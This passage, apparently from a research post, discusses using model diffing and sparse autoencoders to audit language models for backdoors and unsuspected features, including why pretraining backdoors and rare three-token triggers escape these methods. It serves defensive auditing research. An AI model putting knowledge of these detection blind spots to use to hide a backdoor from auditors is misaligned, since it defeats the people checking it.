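Diffing can find a feature whose direction already exists in the base model, if fine-tuning activates it. Steering along the latent that Kassem and colleagues found in the models trained on bad advice also made the base model misbehave, so fine-tuning had probably activated an existing direction. But if the base model learned a backdoor during pretraining and fine-tuning didn't change it, both models respond to the trigger in the same way, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence.

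### Features nobody suspects

Model diffing is the most promising of these methods when nobody knows what to look for, if the feature fires reasonably often in the comparison text. For rarer features, a researcher could divide a large corpus into 1,000 topics of equal size and fine-tune an SAE on each. A feature confined to one topic would be 1,000 times more common in that topic's training data than in the whole corpus, and nobody would have to guess the topic. This would take 1,000 fine-tuning runs, and it wouldn't help with a feature that fires equally often in every topic.

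A secret trigger is even harder to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, so an arbitrary one is unlikely to appear in any sample. An SAE can't learn a latent for the trigger without examples in its training data, and tilting, ranking and subtraction also need examples.

An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may still be able to guess its behaviour. Someone worried about sabotaged code can collect examples of it, retrieve similar text, train a specialized SAE and test whether any latent makes the model write such code. This can work without the trigger if the backdoor uses a direction that is also active in ordinary text. In Gaperon, SAEs trained without any triggered text still had latents that switched the model's output to French or German on most ordinary prompts. But many clean models can also write sabotaged code when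 steered, so finding such a latent doesn't prove that a backdoor exists.
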